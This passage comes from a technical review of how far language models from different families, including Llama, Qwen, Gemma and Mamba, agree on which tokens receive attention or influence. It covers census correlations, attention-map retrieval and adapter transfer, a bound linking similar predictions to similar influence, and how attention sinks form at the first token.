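| 160 million | 0.949 | 0.91 |
| 410 million | 0.942 | 0.90 |

The estimate for the largest size matches the measured 0.900, and the average of the five is 0.82. The low figure for seeds therefore comes mostly from very small models. The two largest sizes are the better reference for a comparison with Llama or Gemma, and Maiorca and colleagues recommend the same for their headline figure. Even these are far smaller than most models in the census, and nobody has trained ten copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama to measure how well they agree.

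Even by this reference, instruction training moves the profile less than a change of seed does, since 0.968 is above 0.90.

### Punctuation, and the choice of texts

The models might agree only on something trivial, such as that commas and full stops get a different amount of attention from words. Maiorca and colleagues tested this by deleting classes of characters before ranking the rest:

| Characters kept | Share of the text | One model with the average of the others | Two models |
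|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.867 | 0.761 |
| All but punctuation | 90.8% | 0.871 | 0.766 |
| All but punctuation and whitespace | 87.6% | 0.873 | 0.771 |
| Punctuation only | 5.0% | 0.865 | 0.760 |
| Whitespace only | 2.3% | 0.734 | 0.617 |

Excluding punctuation and whitespace raises agreement slightly, so the models agree on which words get more attention than others. They agree about equally well on which punctuation marks get more attention. The low figure for whitespace is based on little text, because this test keeps a character only where every model has a whitespace token, and 205 of the 850 documents have no such character.

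The length factor in marginal attention doesn't produce the result either. With plain attention weights, which don't include how much a head writes from a token, agreement is 0.861 with the average and 0.749 between two models.

The choice of documents matters somewhat more. Maiorca and colleagues ran 12 of the models on a second sample of 8,292 natural documents that hardly overlaps with the first. Each model agreed with the average of the other eleven at 0.836, and pairs of models agreed at 0.728. The first figure dropped partly because the average included fewer models, but these twelve models also agree a little less in pairs. Within the main sample, agreement is high in all 17 kinds of text, though much lower on artificial strings such as random DNA letters.

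Nearly all of the text is English. The documents are short by current standards because Maiorca and colleagues capped them at 2,048 tokens, the most that several of the older models can process. They chose a wider variety of models over longer documents, which is reasonable for testing whether very different models agree. But many design differences between current models only matter in longer texts. For example, a 2,048-token sliding window, like the one in Muse Glimmer, would not cut anything off in these documents. It is not yet known whether the attention patterns of Llama and Gemma still agree on a 100,000-token contract.

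### Which words receive attention

The census establishes that models favour the same tokens, but leaves open what those tokens have in common. Maiorca and colleagues tried to predict the average profile of the models from properties of the text alone. They used 550 documents from 11 kinds of English prose and five groups of properties for each word:

- its position in the document;
- its surface form, meaning its length, capital letters, punctuation, and whether it begins or ends a sentence;
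- its frequency, both in general and in the texts themselves;
- its predictability, meaning how surprising the word and the one after it are in context;
- its grammatical role, such as its part of speech and how many other words depend on it.

A ridge regression, which is a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, used all five groups to predict the average profile. On documents it had not seen, its predictions correlated with that profile at 0.52. Under the same word-based scoring, a single model's profile correlates with the average of the others at 0.88, so the regression misses much of what the models share.

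Grammatical role was the best single predictor, followed by surface form, predictability and frequency. Position predicted nothing, as expected, because the scoring removes its effect. When Maiorca and colleagues dropped one group of predictors at a time from the full regression, the score fell most without grammatical role or predictability. It fell only a little without surface form or frequency, which suggests that the other groups already contain most of the predictive information in these two.

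The regression measures how well each group predicts attention, so it doesn't give a rule such as "nouns get more attention than verbs". A linear model also can't capture properties that depend on the whole document. For example, a name that the rest of a story depends on may well receive more attention than a name mentioned in passing, even if the two have the same grammar, length and frequency. Such cases could make up some of the shared part that the regression misses, but the experiment doesn't test this.

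### Values for Llama, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss

Maiorca and colleagues report averages over all models and over the classes of pairs above. They give no separate numbers for Llama, Qwen, Gemma or gpt-oss in their text or tables. These four families supply 22 of the 67 models: 12 versions of Qwen, six of Gemma, and two each of Llama and gpt-oss. Pairs of models from two different families in this group number 148, or about 7% of all pairs.

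The overall average can't be used to infer much about these 148 pairs because they are such a small share of the total. If they agreed at only 0.50, the remaining pairs would need to average just 0.78 to give the published 0.761. Nothing suggests that the four families are outliers, and based on pairs of models with different labs, data and tokenizers, the natural guess for a Llama and a Gemma is about 0.755. But the middle 90% of those pairs range from 0.547 to 0.868, so any particular pair could be far from this guess. The guess is least certain for gpt-oss, which has only two models in the census and four pairs with a Llama. The census includes no closed models, and gpt-oss is the only stand-in for OpenAI's.

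Liang and colleagues do report results by name for Llama, Qwen and Gemma, but not for gpt-oss. Six of the twelve models they studied are causal, like those in the census: Qwen2 1.5B and 7B, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. The other six are versions of BERT, RoBERTa and Electra, older models that were trained on text with missing or replaced words and in which every token can attend to tokens before and after it.

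For their retrieval test with first-order maps, the table shows how often the best match among another model's 1,000 maps was the map of the same sentence:

| Map to be matched comes from | Search among maps of Qwen2 1.5B | Search among maps of Gemma 2 2B | Search among maps of Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | | 83.2% | 92.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.6% | | 94.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.9% | 95.3% | |

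The correct map was among the five best matches in 89% to 97% of cases. Llama matches both Qwen and Gemma well, but Qwen and Gemma match each other less well. The percentages measure how often the correct map was found rather than how similar the maps are, so two matching maps can still differ in much of their detail.

The three older models did worse overall. BERT and Electra matched each other in about 92% of cases, but searches involving RoBERTa succeeded in only 52% to 76%. Large overlap between families is therefore common in these experiments, but it does not occur in every pair of transformers.

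### Recognising sentences across families

In their other test, Liang and colleagues trained an image classifier on maps from two families and tested it on the third. For maps of the same order, accuracy was 86.2% to 91.9% on the four Gemma and Llama models but only 49.9% on Qwen2 7B. On Qwen2 1.5B it was 52.6% with first-order maps, 67.1% with second-order maps and 76.5% with third-order maps.

Even 50% is about five hundred times better than guessing, but the Qwen results are clearly weaker. Liang and colleagues attribute such differences to factors such as training data and architecture. The retrieval test complicates this explanation, because it correctly matches maps between Qwen2 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B in 93% to 96% of cases without any training. The classifier, by contrast, learns whatever features separate the sentences in Llama and Gemma maps, and if some of those features are peculiar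 to these two families, they will mislead it on Qwen. Part of the weakness probably reflects a real difference between the models, since Qwen and Gemma were also the worst match in the retrieval test, and part probably comes from the classifier.

Liang and colleagues also compared their maps with three older ways of summarising a model's attention. Besides attention rollout, they tested IRNL and ALTI, which estimate how much each token contributes to an output from the lengths of vectors and the distances between them. ALTI is the method of Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà. IRNL and ALTI existed only for models like BERT, so Liang and colleagues had to derive versions for causal models themselves. The results for one causal and one older model were:

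| Map | Accuracy on Qwen2 1.5B | Accuracy on Electra-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 27.9% | 13.6% |
| IRNL | 18.5% | 55.2% |
| ALTI | 22.6% | 86.8% |
| First-order attention | 52.6% | 95.2% |
| Second-order attention | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| Third-order attention | 76.5% | 58.1% |

The best order-level map beats every alternative on both models, but accuracy falls from the first order to the third on Electra and rises on Qwen. On Electra, ALTI also beats the second- and third-order maps. Qwen would therefore appear to have much less in common with other families if only first-order maps were tested than if only third-order maps were. Liang and colleagues' general preference for the first order, which exceeded 90% in several settings, doesn't hold for Qwen2 1.5B.

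All of these tests use sentences cut to 50 words, so they show agreement only within single sentences. The census covers whole passages but gives less detail about each family. In both studies, the text largely determines which tokens a trained model attends to, once differences in heads, layers and tokenizers are averaged out.

### Reading grammar from attention maps

If different models produce similar attention maps for a sentence, the maps may reflect properties of the sentence itself. Liang and colleagues tested whether grammar is one of those properties. They used dependency parsing, which links every word except the main one to the word it depends on. In "The cat sat", "The" depends on "cat", and "cat" depends on "sat" as its subject.

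They trained a separate network to find these links using only a model's attention map, then tested it on new sentences. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of words the network linked to the right word. The second is the percentage for which it also labeled the relation correctly, for example as "subject".

| Map | Qwen2 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 50.5 / 29.8 | 44.2 / 22.0 | 53.8 / 35.6 |
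| First-order attention | 63.6 / 48.2 | 62.3 / 46.0 | 63.0 / 48.2 |
| Second-order attention | 60.6 / 43.9 | 57.3 / 38.9 | 58.9 / 42.9 |
| Third-order attention | 55.2 / 36.8 | 51.9 / 32.3 | 51.0 / 33.4 |

With first-order maps, the three families are within 1.4 percentage points of one another in the share of grammatical links they get correct, so about the same amount of grammar can be recovered from each. The older models did better, with more than 80% of links correct. They let words attend in both directions, which gives the network more context.

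Rollouts of different texts look nearly alike, yet a network that saw only rollouts still got about half of the links right. It could have done this partly by learning general patterns in the language, for example that an article usually depends on a word shortly after it. If so, first-order maps add 9 to 18 percentage points to what such patterns provide. That is real information about the individual sentence, but much less than a reader would infer from the 63% score alone.

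A successful probe also shows only that the information is present in the maps. The parsing network was trained on annotated sentences, so it may have learned to combine weak signals in the maps in a way that the language model never does. To find out whether Llama relies on these signals, one would have to disrupt them and check whether the model performs worse.

The result may be compatible with the conclusion of Maiorca and colleagues that the shared profile doesn't align strongly with classical syntactic structure, despite the apparent conflict. Liang and colleagues predicted grammar from attention, while Maiorca and colleagues predicted attention from grammar and other properties. If attention reflects grammar and many other things, the first prediction can succeed fairly well while the second falls short. Liang and colleagues also gave their network the full map, which contains the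 information about pairs of words that a parser needs.

### Moving an adapter from Llama to Qwen

Liang and colleagues then used the similarity to build an adapter that takes first- and second-order attention maps as input. An adapter is a small network trained on top of a frozen language model to make it do a particular task. It normally works only with the model it was trained on, because its input is that model's internal vectors, and another model's vectors have different meanings. Liang and colleagues trained their adapter on one model and connected it to another without further training.

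One of their tasks was relation extraction, in which the system has to name the relation between two things in a sentence, such as a person and a place of birth. As a baseline they gave each language model a written prompt with no examples. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Adapter trained on | Used with Qwen2 1.5B | Used with Gemma 2 2B | Used with Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter, prompt only | 7.69 | 5.01 | 14.65 |
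| Qwen2 1.5B | 34.90 | 30.95 | 31.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 21.17 | 34.73 | 23.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.49 | 33.49 | 35.57 |

Liang and colleagues write in their introduction that moving an adapter from Llama to Qwen raises accuracy from 7.69% to 34.90%. According to their detailed results, the second figure should be 30.49%, and 34.90% is the accuracy of an adapter both trained and used on Qwen.

The Llama adapter reaches 87% of the accuracy of an adapter trained on the target model itself when applied to Qwen, and 96% when applied to Gemma. These figures measure transfer better than the gain over the prompt does. Much of that gain would appear with any reasonable adapter, because the adapter has trained on the task and the small language model being prompted hasn't.

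The Qwen adapter keeps 89% on Gemma, but the Gemma adapter keeps only 61% on Qwen. Similarity between two sets of maps is the same in both directions, and the rates in the retrieval test were almost equal for this pair. The difference must therefore come partly from which features each adapter learned to use.

Results were weaker on named-entity recognition, which means finding the names of people, places and organisations. Liang and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines the share of names found with the share of answers that are right. An adapter moved from Llama 3.2 3B to Qwen2 1.5B scored 27.5, about half the 53.8 of Qwen's own adapter. Gemma 2 9B scored 53.8 with a prompt alone, but only about 10 with adapters from the two Qwen models. Liang and colleagues conclude that the method effectively improves models it was not trained on. Their results support this for most of the small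 models, but not for the more capable Gemma 2 9B on this task.

The transfer supports the claim that attention maps from different families are similar. It is a more demanding test than retrieval because the adapter has to extract useful details from an unfamiliar model's maps. It doesn't show that Qwen acquired anything from Llama, because Qwen's weights stay the same and the adapter produces the answer from the maps. It also doesn't show that the two models have matching heads, since the maps average over all heads in a layer.

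Liang and colleagues suggest that a company could train such an adapter on an open model and use it with a closed one. But only the closed model's developer could connect it, because the adapter needs attention maps that outside users can't get.

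## Why models agree on which tokens matter

In the census, pairs of models have an average agreement of 0.76 on which tokens of a text receive attention, although nobody trained them to agree. Maiorca and colleagues trace this agreement to the models' predictions. Models trained to predict similar text make similar predictions. If two models' predictions stay similar even when the input changes slightly, those predictions must depend on the same input tokens. In a transformer, the attention a token receives roughly indicates how much the predictions depend on it.

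The claim about dependence is proved under certain assumptions, and measurements support the claim about attention. The argument does not require the models to work alike internally, so if it is right, their agreement on which tokens matter is weak evidence of a shared mechanism.

### Measuring how much predictions depend on a token

At every position, a language model outputs a score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary, and a softmax turns these scores into probabilities for the next token. The input at each position is a vector called the token's embedding. A small change to one token's embedding can change the logits at that position and at every later one. The input-output Jacobian is the table of rates at which each logit changes with each component of each embedding.

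Let $J_{t,s}$ be the part of the table that links input token $s$ to the logits at position $t$. Its size is the Frobenius norm $\lVert J_{t,s}\rVert_F$, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Maiorca and colleagues define the per-token influence of token $s$ as its share of the total:

$$j_s = \frac{\sum_{t \ge s} \lVert J_{t,s}\rVert_F}{\sum_{t}\sum_{s' \le t} \lVert J_{t,s'}\rVert_F}$$

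With invented sizes for "The cat sat":

| Logits at | Nudge "The" | Nudge "cat" | Nudge "sat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1.0 | | |
| cat | 0.5 | 1.5 | |
| sat | 0.2 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

The columns add up to 1.7, 3.3 and 2.0, so the influence profile is 0.24, 0.47 and 0.29.

These shares add up to 1 over the text, as a per-token attention profile does, so the two are easy to compare. But influence covers the model's whole computation, including the feed-forward blocks and information that travels in several steps. It is also defined for models without attention.

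### Why attention approximates influence

Take a single attention layer and hold its attention patterns fixed. If $x_s$ is the vector of token $s$, head $h$ adds this to position $t$:

$$\sum_{s \le t} A^{(h)}_{t,s}\, x_s W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$$

The sum is linear in $x_s$, so the head's part of the Jacobian is simply $J^{(h)}_{t,s} = A^{(h)}_{t,s} W_V^{(h)} W_O^{(h)}$. Multiplying $x_s$ by this matrix and taking the length of the result gives the attention weight times the length of what the head writes from token $s$, which is exactly the quantity that marginal attention adds up. Leaving out the normalisation, attention and influence are therefore

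$$a_s \propto \sum_{t \ge s} \sum_h \bigl\lVert x_s J^{(h)}_{t,s} \bigr\rVert, \qquad j_s \propto \sum_{t \ge s} \Bigl\lVert \sum_h J^{(h)}_{t,s} \Bigr\rVert_F$$

Attention adds up the sizes of the heads' contributions, whereas influence adds the contributions first and then takes the size of the total. If one head copies a token and another erases it, both count towards attention, but their combined influence is zero. Maiorca and colleagues tested for this cancellation in four fully trained models. The combined contribution was at most 17% smaller than it would be if the heads wrote in perpendicular directions, and the two methods ranked the tokens almost identically, with correlations between 0.95 and 0.98.

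The attention formula also measures a token's effect along the token's own vector, while the influence formula measures it in all directions. The difference is small if the token vectors have similar lengths and no special orientation.

The argument is weaker for a whole model than for a single layer. The Jacobian of a deep model contains single-step routes, to which the argument applies, and routes through several layers, as in attention rollout. These longer routes would leave the profile unchanged if later layers attended evenly to the tokens that relay the information. Maiorca and colleagues acknowledge that causal masking makes this impossible, but they expect the deviations to depend mostly on position, and their scoring removes position effects. They present the derivation as a heuristic, so evidence for the approximation has to come from measurement.

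In Qwen2.5-0.5B, across 85 documents, attention and influence correlated at 0.635 when compared on the same document and at 0.022 when compared on different documents. The size of the Jacobian was estimated from random probes at a sample of positions, because computing every entry would take too long. Without the length factor, which comes from the derivation, the correlation fell from 0.635 to 0.534. The link is real but moderate, and the evidence for it in this form comes from one small model.

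### From similar predictions to similar influence

The theorem concerns two models whose logits differ by at most $\delta$ at every position, including after a small nudge to any one embedding in any direction. It rests on three assumptions:

- Both models are smooth. When an embedding moves by a distance $r$, the Jacobian changes by at most $Mr$, for some constant $M$.
- Every prediction depends, by at least some minimum amount, on the last token the model has read.
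- The dependence on earlier tokens falls towards zero with distance, at a rate that doesn't depend on the length of the text.

Under these assumptions, the influence profiles of the two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$. This bound shrinks to zero as $\delta$ and $M$ go to zero, and it doesn't grow with the length of the text.

The core of the proof is short. Move one embedding a distance $r$. Each model's logits change by $r$ times its Jacobian in that direction, with an error of at most $\tfrac12 Mr^2$ from curvature. The models' logits were within $\delta$ of each other before the move and still are afterwards, so the two changes differ by at most $2\delta$. Dividing by $r$, the Jacobians differ in that direction by at most

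$$\frac{2\delta}{r} + Mr$$

The first term is large when the step is tiny and the second when it is long, so the best step is in between, at $r = \sqrt{2\delta/M}$. If the logits still agree that far out, this gives a bound of $2\sqrt{2M\delta}$. With $M = 1$, the bound is 0.28 for $\delta = 0.01$ and 0.028 for $\delta = 0.0001$, so making the predictions a hundred times closer makes the bound on the difference between the Jacobians ten times smaller. Extending this to whole profiles requires the other two assumptions, which ensure that distant tokens can't add up to a large difference and that the total we divide by isn't close to zero.

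The theorem requires the models to agree on nudged embeddings as well as on real text. Two curves can cross at a point and have different slopes there, so agreement on real text alone would not prove that the models' Jacobians match. Agreement on nudged embeddings is a demanding condition, because a nudged embedding usually corresponds to no actual token. The theorem also assumes that both models take the same embeddings as input. Llama and Gemma each have their own, so applying the theorem to them requires imagining a common input space.

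Maiorca and colleagues checked the assumptions on samples of text and found nothing that contradicts them, but they don't use the measurements to calculate $\varepsilon$ for real models. It would probably be too large to be useful. The bound has the form

$$\varepsilon = \frac{2}{\sqrt{c}}\,\min_k \bigl(k\eta + 2\psi(k)\bigr)$$

where $\eta$ is the bound on the Jacobians from above, $\psi(k)$ limits the dependence on tokens at least $k$ positions back, and $c$ comes from the assumption about the last token. In their models, between a fifth and a third of the dependence lies more than 512 tokens back. For $k = 512$ the distant tokens alone then contribute at least 0.8 to the bound, when no two profiles can differ by more than 2. A larger $k$ reduces this part but multiplies $\eta$. The theorem explains why agreement should improve as predictions converge, not why it is 0.76.

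Nielsen and Marconato (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can have almost the same output probabilities and still have dissimilar internal representations. They observed the same in models trained on small images. Similar predictions put much tighter limits on which inputs matter than on how the models process those inputs.

### How much of the agreement this explains

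The theorem predicts that models with closer logits have more similar influence. Maiorca and colleagues tested this on 26 pairs of models, with both models in each pair sharing a tokenizer: 15 pairs of Pythia models, ten of Qwen2.5 models and one of Hugging Face's small SmolLM2 models. Agreement in influence fell as the difference between the logits grew, with a correlation of −0.88. For attention, the same trend appeared only within each tokenizer group, not across all 26 pairs. Both models in each pair come from the same family, so the test doesn't cover comparisons between families, such as Llama with Gemma.

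Across families they compared 16 models on 100 documents. They replaced the full Jacobian with a cheaper proxy, the gradient of the log-probability of the actual next token, and used attention without the length factor:

| Profile | One model with the average of the others | Own family left out | Two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.861 | 0.808 | 0.765 |
| Influence | 0.772 | 0.677 | 0.630 |

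Influence is clearly shared, but attention is shared more. That is awkward for an account in which models agree on attention because attention tracks influence. Suppose that this were the only connection, and that whatever else shapes a model's attention were peculiar to that model. The correlation between two models' attention would then be the product of the three links between them:

$$0.534 \times 0.630 \times 0.534 \approx 0.18$$

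The measured value is 0.765. Noise in the influence estimates makes the links look weaker than they are, but each link would have to be about 0.91 to account for the measured value. So the models' attention patterns probably share something that influence doesn't capture. This could come from their shared softmax design, shared responses to simple features of tokens, or both.

Architecture alone doesn't produce the agreement, though. Maiorca and colleagues compared Pythia-410M's attention at 28 training checkpoints with the average of four finished models from other families. The agreement was near zero when the weights were random, and it stayed there until the model's loss fell below 2.51 bits per character, the loss of a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it. By the end of training, the agreement had risen to 0.84.

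This timing fits the explanation well. A model that predicts no better than a bigram model may gain little from earlier tokens, so training doesn't push its attention towards any particular ones. The agreement then rose quickly and was nearly complete by step 8,000 of 143,000, while the loss kept falling. The models therefore seem to learn most of what they share in an early and fairly basic stage of training. The experiment covers one training run and 60 passages of at most 512 tokens.

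### Models without attention

The strongest evidence that the shared profile comes from prediction is that models without attention have it too. Mamba and RWKV-4 are recurrent language models, which carry a running summary of the text as Gated DeltaNet layers do. They have no attention patterns, so their Jacobians are compared instead.

Maiorca and colleagues computed the influence profiles of four Mamba models, with 130 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and two RWKV-4 models. They compared these profiles with the average attention profile of the census models on the same 100 documents. The Mamba models scored between 0.42 and 0.47, while the influence profile of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a transformer, scored 0.50. All six recurrent models scored far above a profile based on position alone.

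A model with no attention heads depends on much the same tokens that transformers attend to, and nearly as strongly as a transformer does. Similar predictions are enough to make two models agree on which tokens matter, so we can't infer from their agreement that they have similar heads, or any heads.

The reference value of 0.50 limits what this result shows. The part of the attention profile that influence captures doesn't require attention, but the rest, which the calculation above suggests is large, could still come from the softmax design. The comparison also included only one transformer, 15 of the 100 documents were artificial strings, and Maiorca and colleagues didn't measure how close the recurrent models' predictions are to those of transformers.

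Language models trained on the same text probably make similar predictions, even when their architectures differ. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained a Pythia-style transformer, a Mamba and an RWKV-4 model on the same text in the same order, with six seeds each. From step 80 of 4,000 onwards, the log-probabilities that any two of these models gave to the same words correlated at 0.93 or more, whether or not the two shared an architecture.

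#### How different Mamba is inside

"Without attention" needs some qualification. In simplified form, Mamba updates its running summary $h$ at each token by

$$h_t = \alpha_t h_{t-1} + \beta_t x_t$$

where $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ depend on the input. After three tokens the summary is $\beta_3 x_3 + \alpha_3\beta_2 x_2 + \alpha_3\alpha_2\beta_1 x_1$, so every earlier token has a weight, and one can arrange these weights in a matrix like an attention pattern. *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) plots such matrices for Mamba-130M beside the attention patterns of Pythia-160M and finds them similar. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends this to RWKV and another recurrent design, Griffin. Both compare the matrices by eye. Still, Mamba and a transformer have more in common than their task, since both mix tokens with weights that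 depend on the text.

Some of their internal features also match. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's internal vectors into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. For each Pythia-160M feature, they looked for the Mamba-130M feature that was active on the same tokens. The best matches had an average correlation of 0.74, almost as high as the 0.76 between two Pythia models with different seeds. The pool of Mamba features was twice as large, which raises its score slightly, and the closest matches were mostly simple features that respond to a single token.

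The mechanisms match less closely. Induction is the ability to continue a repeated sequence, such as predicting "B" after "A B … A". Wang and colleagues found that Mamba has a counterpart to the circuit that performs induction in transformers, but Mamba often stores a token's information one position late. It does this with the help of a short convolution, an operation that blends a few neighbouring tokens. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) reports that, in artificial recall tasks, Mamba performs induction through these convolutions rather than its running summary. When the researchers removed the convolutions in one of the tasks, Mamba learned to perform induction in a way closer to attention.

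Two models can thus depend on the same tokens and have many similar features, yet carry out a task with different parts. The agreement on tokens would look the same if the parts were identical, so telling these cases apart requires examining the parts themselves.

### Is it only surface statistics?

The models may agree only because they react to the same superficial properties of text, such as rare words and capital letters. If so, they should still agree on meaningless text.

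To a considerable extent they do. The census included 150 artificial documents: one short sentence repeated over and over, random strings of the four DNA letters, and rows of random symbols. On these a model agreed with the average of the others at 0.611, against 0.867 on natural text, and two models agreed at 0.409 instead of 0.761. Maiorca and colleagues also scrambled real documents. Among Pythia models, agreement was:

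| Text | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Real text | 0.828 |
| Shuffled words | 0.720 |
| Random tokens | 0.597 |

A sequence of random tokens has no grammar, no topic and almost nothing to predict. It leaves only the tokens themselves, with their spelling and how common they are in training text. Models that share a tokenizer and training data evidently respond to these properties in similar ways. Shuffling the words of a document keeps its vocabulary and topic but lowers agreement by 0.11, so word order also contributes.

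Correlations don't divide into shares, so the ratio of 0.597 to 0.828 doesn't mean that 72% of the agreement is superficial. The features behind the agreement on random tokens may also differ from those that matter in real text. The sizes of the gaps are uncertain too, because the 2,048-token limit covers fewer characters of scrambled text than of real text. Maiorca and colleagues stand by only one comparison, that agreement is higher on real text than on shuffled words.

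Two results from the census count against a purely superficial explanation. Models still agreed after punctuation and whitespace were removed, and the regression on word properties explained only about a third as much of the variation in the shared profile as a single model's profile did (squared correlations of 0.27 and 0.77). Part of the remaining agreement may still be superficial, since the regression included only a few properties.

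Surface statistics are also less distinct from deeper explanations than they seem. Michaelov and colleagues explained up to 98% of the variation in the probabilities models gave to words with three simple quantities: how common the word is, how often it follows the few words before it, and how close it is in meaning to its context. If predictions largely reflect these statistics, at least in models of up to 12 billion parameters, then the attention that helps produce those predictions will too.

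### The dispute over syntax

Liang and colleagues conclude that the attention maps models share mainly encode syntax, but Maiorca and colleagues see no strong alignment between the shared profile and syntax.

Part of the disagreement arises because only a full map records links between words. Suppose word 3 attends to word 1 and word 4 attends to word 2. If they swap targets, words 1 and 2 receive as much attention as before, but both links change. The maps of Liang and colleagues would show this change, but the profile of Maiorca and colleagues would not. A profile can therefore align poorly with syntax even if the full patterns follow syntax closely.

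Liang and colleagues' transferable adapters support their view, as their parsing probe does. The adapters did better on two grammatical tasks, dependency parsing and part-of-speech tagging, than on finding names and relations, but this comparison is weak because the tasks differ in difficulty and scoring. A parsing adapter trained on one causal model also beat simple prompting on every other causal model they tried, which is stronger evidence. Some grammatical information must therefore lie in the part of the maps that the models share.

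But this evidence doesn't show that the shared signal is mainly grammar. An adapter that recovers grammar from an attention map shows that the map contains grammatical information, but doesn't show how much else it contains. Even with grammatical role as one of its predictors, the regression left most of the shared profile unexplained, so a good deal of the signal remains unidentified. Tests on scrambled text can't show how much of it is grammar, because shuffling the words destroys both grammar and meaning. Sentences with normal grammar and invented words would be a better test.

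### Shared interactions: a test that does not use attention

If models agree because they make similar predictions, they should also agree on which words matter by a measure that doesn't use attention. *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by hiding every possible combination of ten words in a prompt, 1,024 versions in all, and recording how strongly a model predicted a particular next token each time. It then broke these scores down into "interactions", each of which is the effect a group of words has when all of them are visible, or when at least one is. In one prompt, "strong" and "spatial" together added 0.87 to the score for "variation".

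An interaction counts as shared if it appears in both models and pushes the prediction in the same direction. Among the more advanced open models, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma, shared interactions accounted for 61% to 77% of the prediction score. Older models such as BERT-large and Falcon-7B shared less.

These percentages overstate how much the models agree. Each prediction had only 2 to 22 shared interactions, against 58 to 78 that were not shared. Lou and colleagues add up the positive and negative effects within each group before comparing the groups, so opposing effects cancel. For example, if the shared interactions add up to 2, and the others consist of +5 and −4, the shared part comes to 2 out of 3, or 67%, although the unshared effects are much larger individually. The researchers also chose a target token that both models already ranked highly, which raises the percentages.

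Even so, the result agrees with the findings on influence, in that models from different families depend partly on the same words and combinations of words. Lou and colleagues interpret this as convergence towards similar internal inference patterns. Their method can't show that, because it uses only inputs and outputs. Two models with the same scores on all 1,024 versions of a prompt would have the same interactions, even if they computed those scores differently.

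## Attention sinks: a shared pattern with an architectural cause

Similar predictions explain part of the agreement in attention between model families, but probably not all of it. Shared design may also contribute. Attention sinks, which usually form at the first token, are the clearest example of a pattern caused by shared design.

Xiao and colleagues described and named attention sinks in 2023. In 2024, M. Sun, Chen and colleagues showed in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* that sink tokens tend to have a few enormous values in their residual-stream vectors. That same year, Gu, Pang and colleagues measured sinks in several model families in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*. Since 2025, researchers have traced how sinks form and produced models that hardly have them.

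### Why softmax leads to a sink

The softmax makes every row of an attention pattern add up to one, so a head can't lower all its weights at once. Some heads have nothing useful to contribute at certain positions, such as a head that carries information from a subject to its verb, when the position has no verb. Such a head can keep its output small by putting nearly all its weight on a token whose value vector is very short. *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a 2026 survey, describes this sum-to-one constraint as a widely discussed explanation of sinks.

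Suppose that "The", "cat" and "sat" have the value vectors (0.05, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A head that spreads its attention evenly over them produces an average of length 0.75. If it puts 98% of its attention on "The" and 1% on each of the others, the length falls to 0.06, so the head contributes almost nothing.

Real models fit this picture. In Llama 3 8B, Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key vectors are short too, which seems to conflict with its high attention scores. But a dot product also depends on the angle $\theta$ between query and key:

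$$q \cdot k = \lVert q\rVert\,\lVert k\rVert \cos\theta$$

The first token's key points in a similar direction to most queries, and this outweighs its short length.

If the sum-to-one rule causes sinks, models without it shouldn't develop them. Gu and colleagues trained models with a sigmoid function instead of the softmax. The sigmoid gives each token its own weight between 0 and 1, and the weights don't have to sum to 1. No sinks appeared in these models, which had up to a billion parameters.

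### How the first token becomes a sink

Any token with a suitable key and a value vector with a small norm could serve as the sink. The first token is convenient because every later position can attend to it. It also attends only to itself, so the rest of the text can't change its representation.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced what happens to it in Llama and Qwen models:

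1. Because the first token attends only to itself, each attention layer applies the same linear map to its normalised vector in every text. In the early layers this turns nearly any first token towards one particular direction, $s$.
2. An early feed-forward block amplifies that direction. In a few entries of the vector, its output is roughly $\lambda\,(s \cdot h)^2$, where $h$ is the normalised input and $\lambda$ is very large. Doubling the alignment with $s$ therefore quadruples the output. The resulting entries, called massive activations, can exceed typical values by several orders of magnitude.
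3. Later layers only add to the residual stream, so the massive activations persist until blocks near the end add similar values with the opposite sign.
4. Before each attention layer, the model normalises the vector, which makes the first token look almost the same whatever word it is.

The last step uses a function called RMSNorm, which rescales a vector $h$ with $d$ entries to a fixed length:

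$$\operatorname{RMSNorm}(h) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The invented vectors (2000, 1000, 1, −1) and (2000, 1000, −3, 2) differ only in their small entries, which hold what distinguishes the two tokens. After normalisation, both are about (1.79, 0.89, 0, 0). Every head therefore computes nearly the same key for the first token in every text, and a head can learn queries close to that key.

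The amplification happens in layer 2 of 32 in Llama 2 7B and in layer 7 of 36 in Qwen3 8B. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) found that attention to the first token in Llama 2 7B starts low and jumps around layer 2, where the length of the token's vector also jumps. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer, though Sun and colleagues found two such layers in Qwen2.5 7B.

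The meaning of the first token hardly matters. Sun and colleagues put every vocabulary entry in first position and found massive activations for 99.8% of them in Llama 3 8B, 98.4% in Qwen2.5 7B and 99.9% in Qwen3 8B. Most of the exceptions were rare characters. Full stops and line breaks can become sinks later in a text because many early heads at these positions attend mainly to the token itself, much as the first token can attend only to itself.

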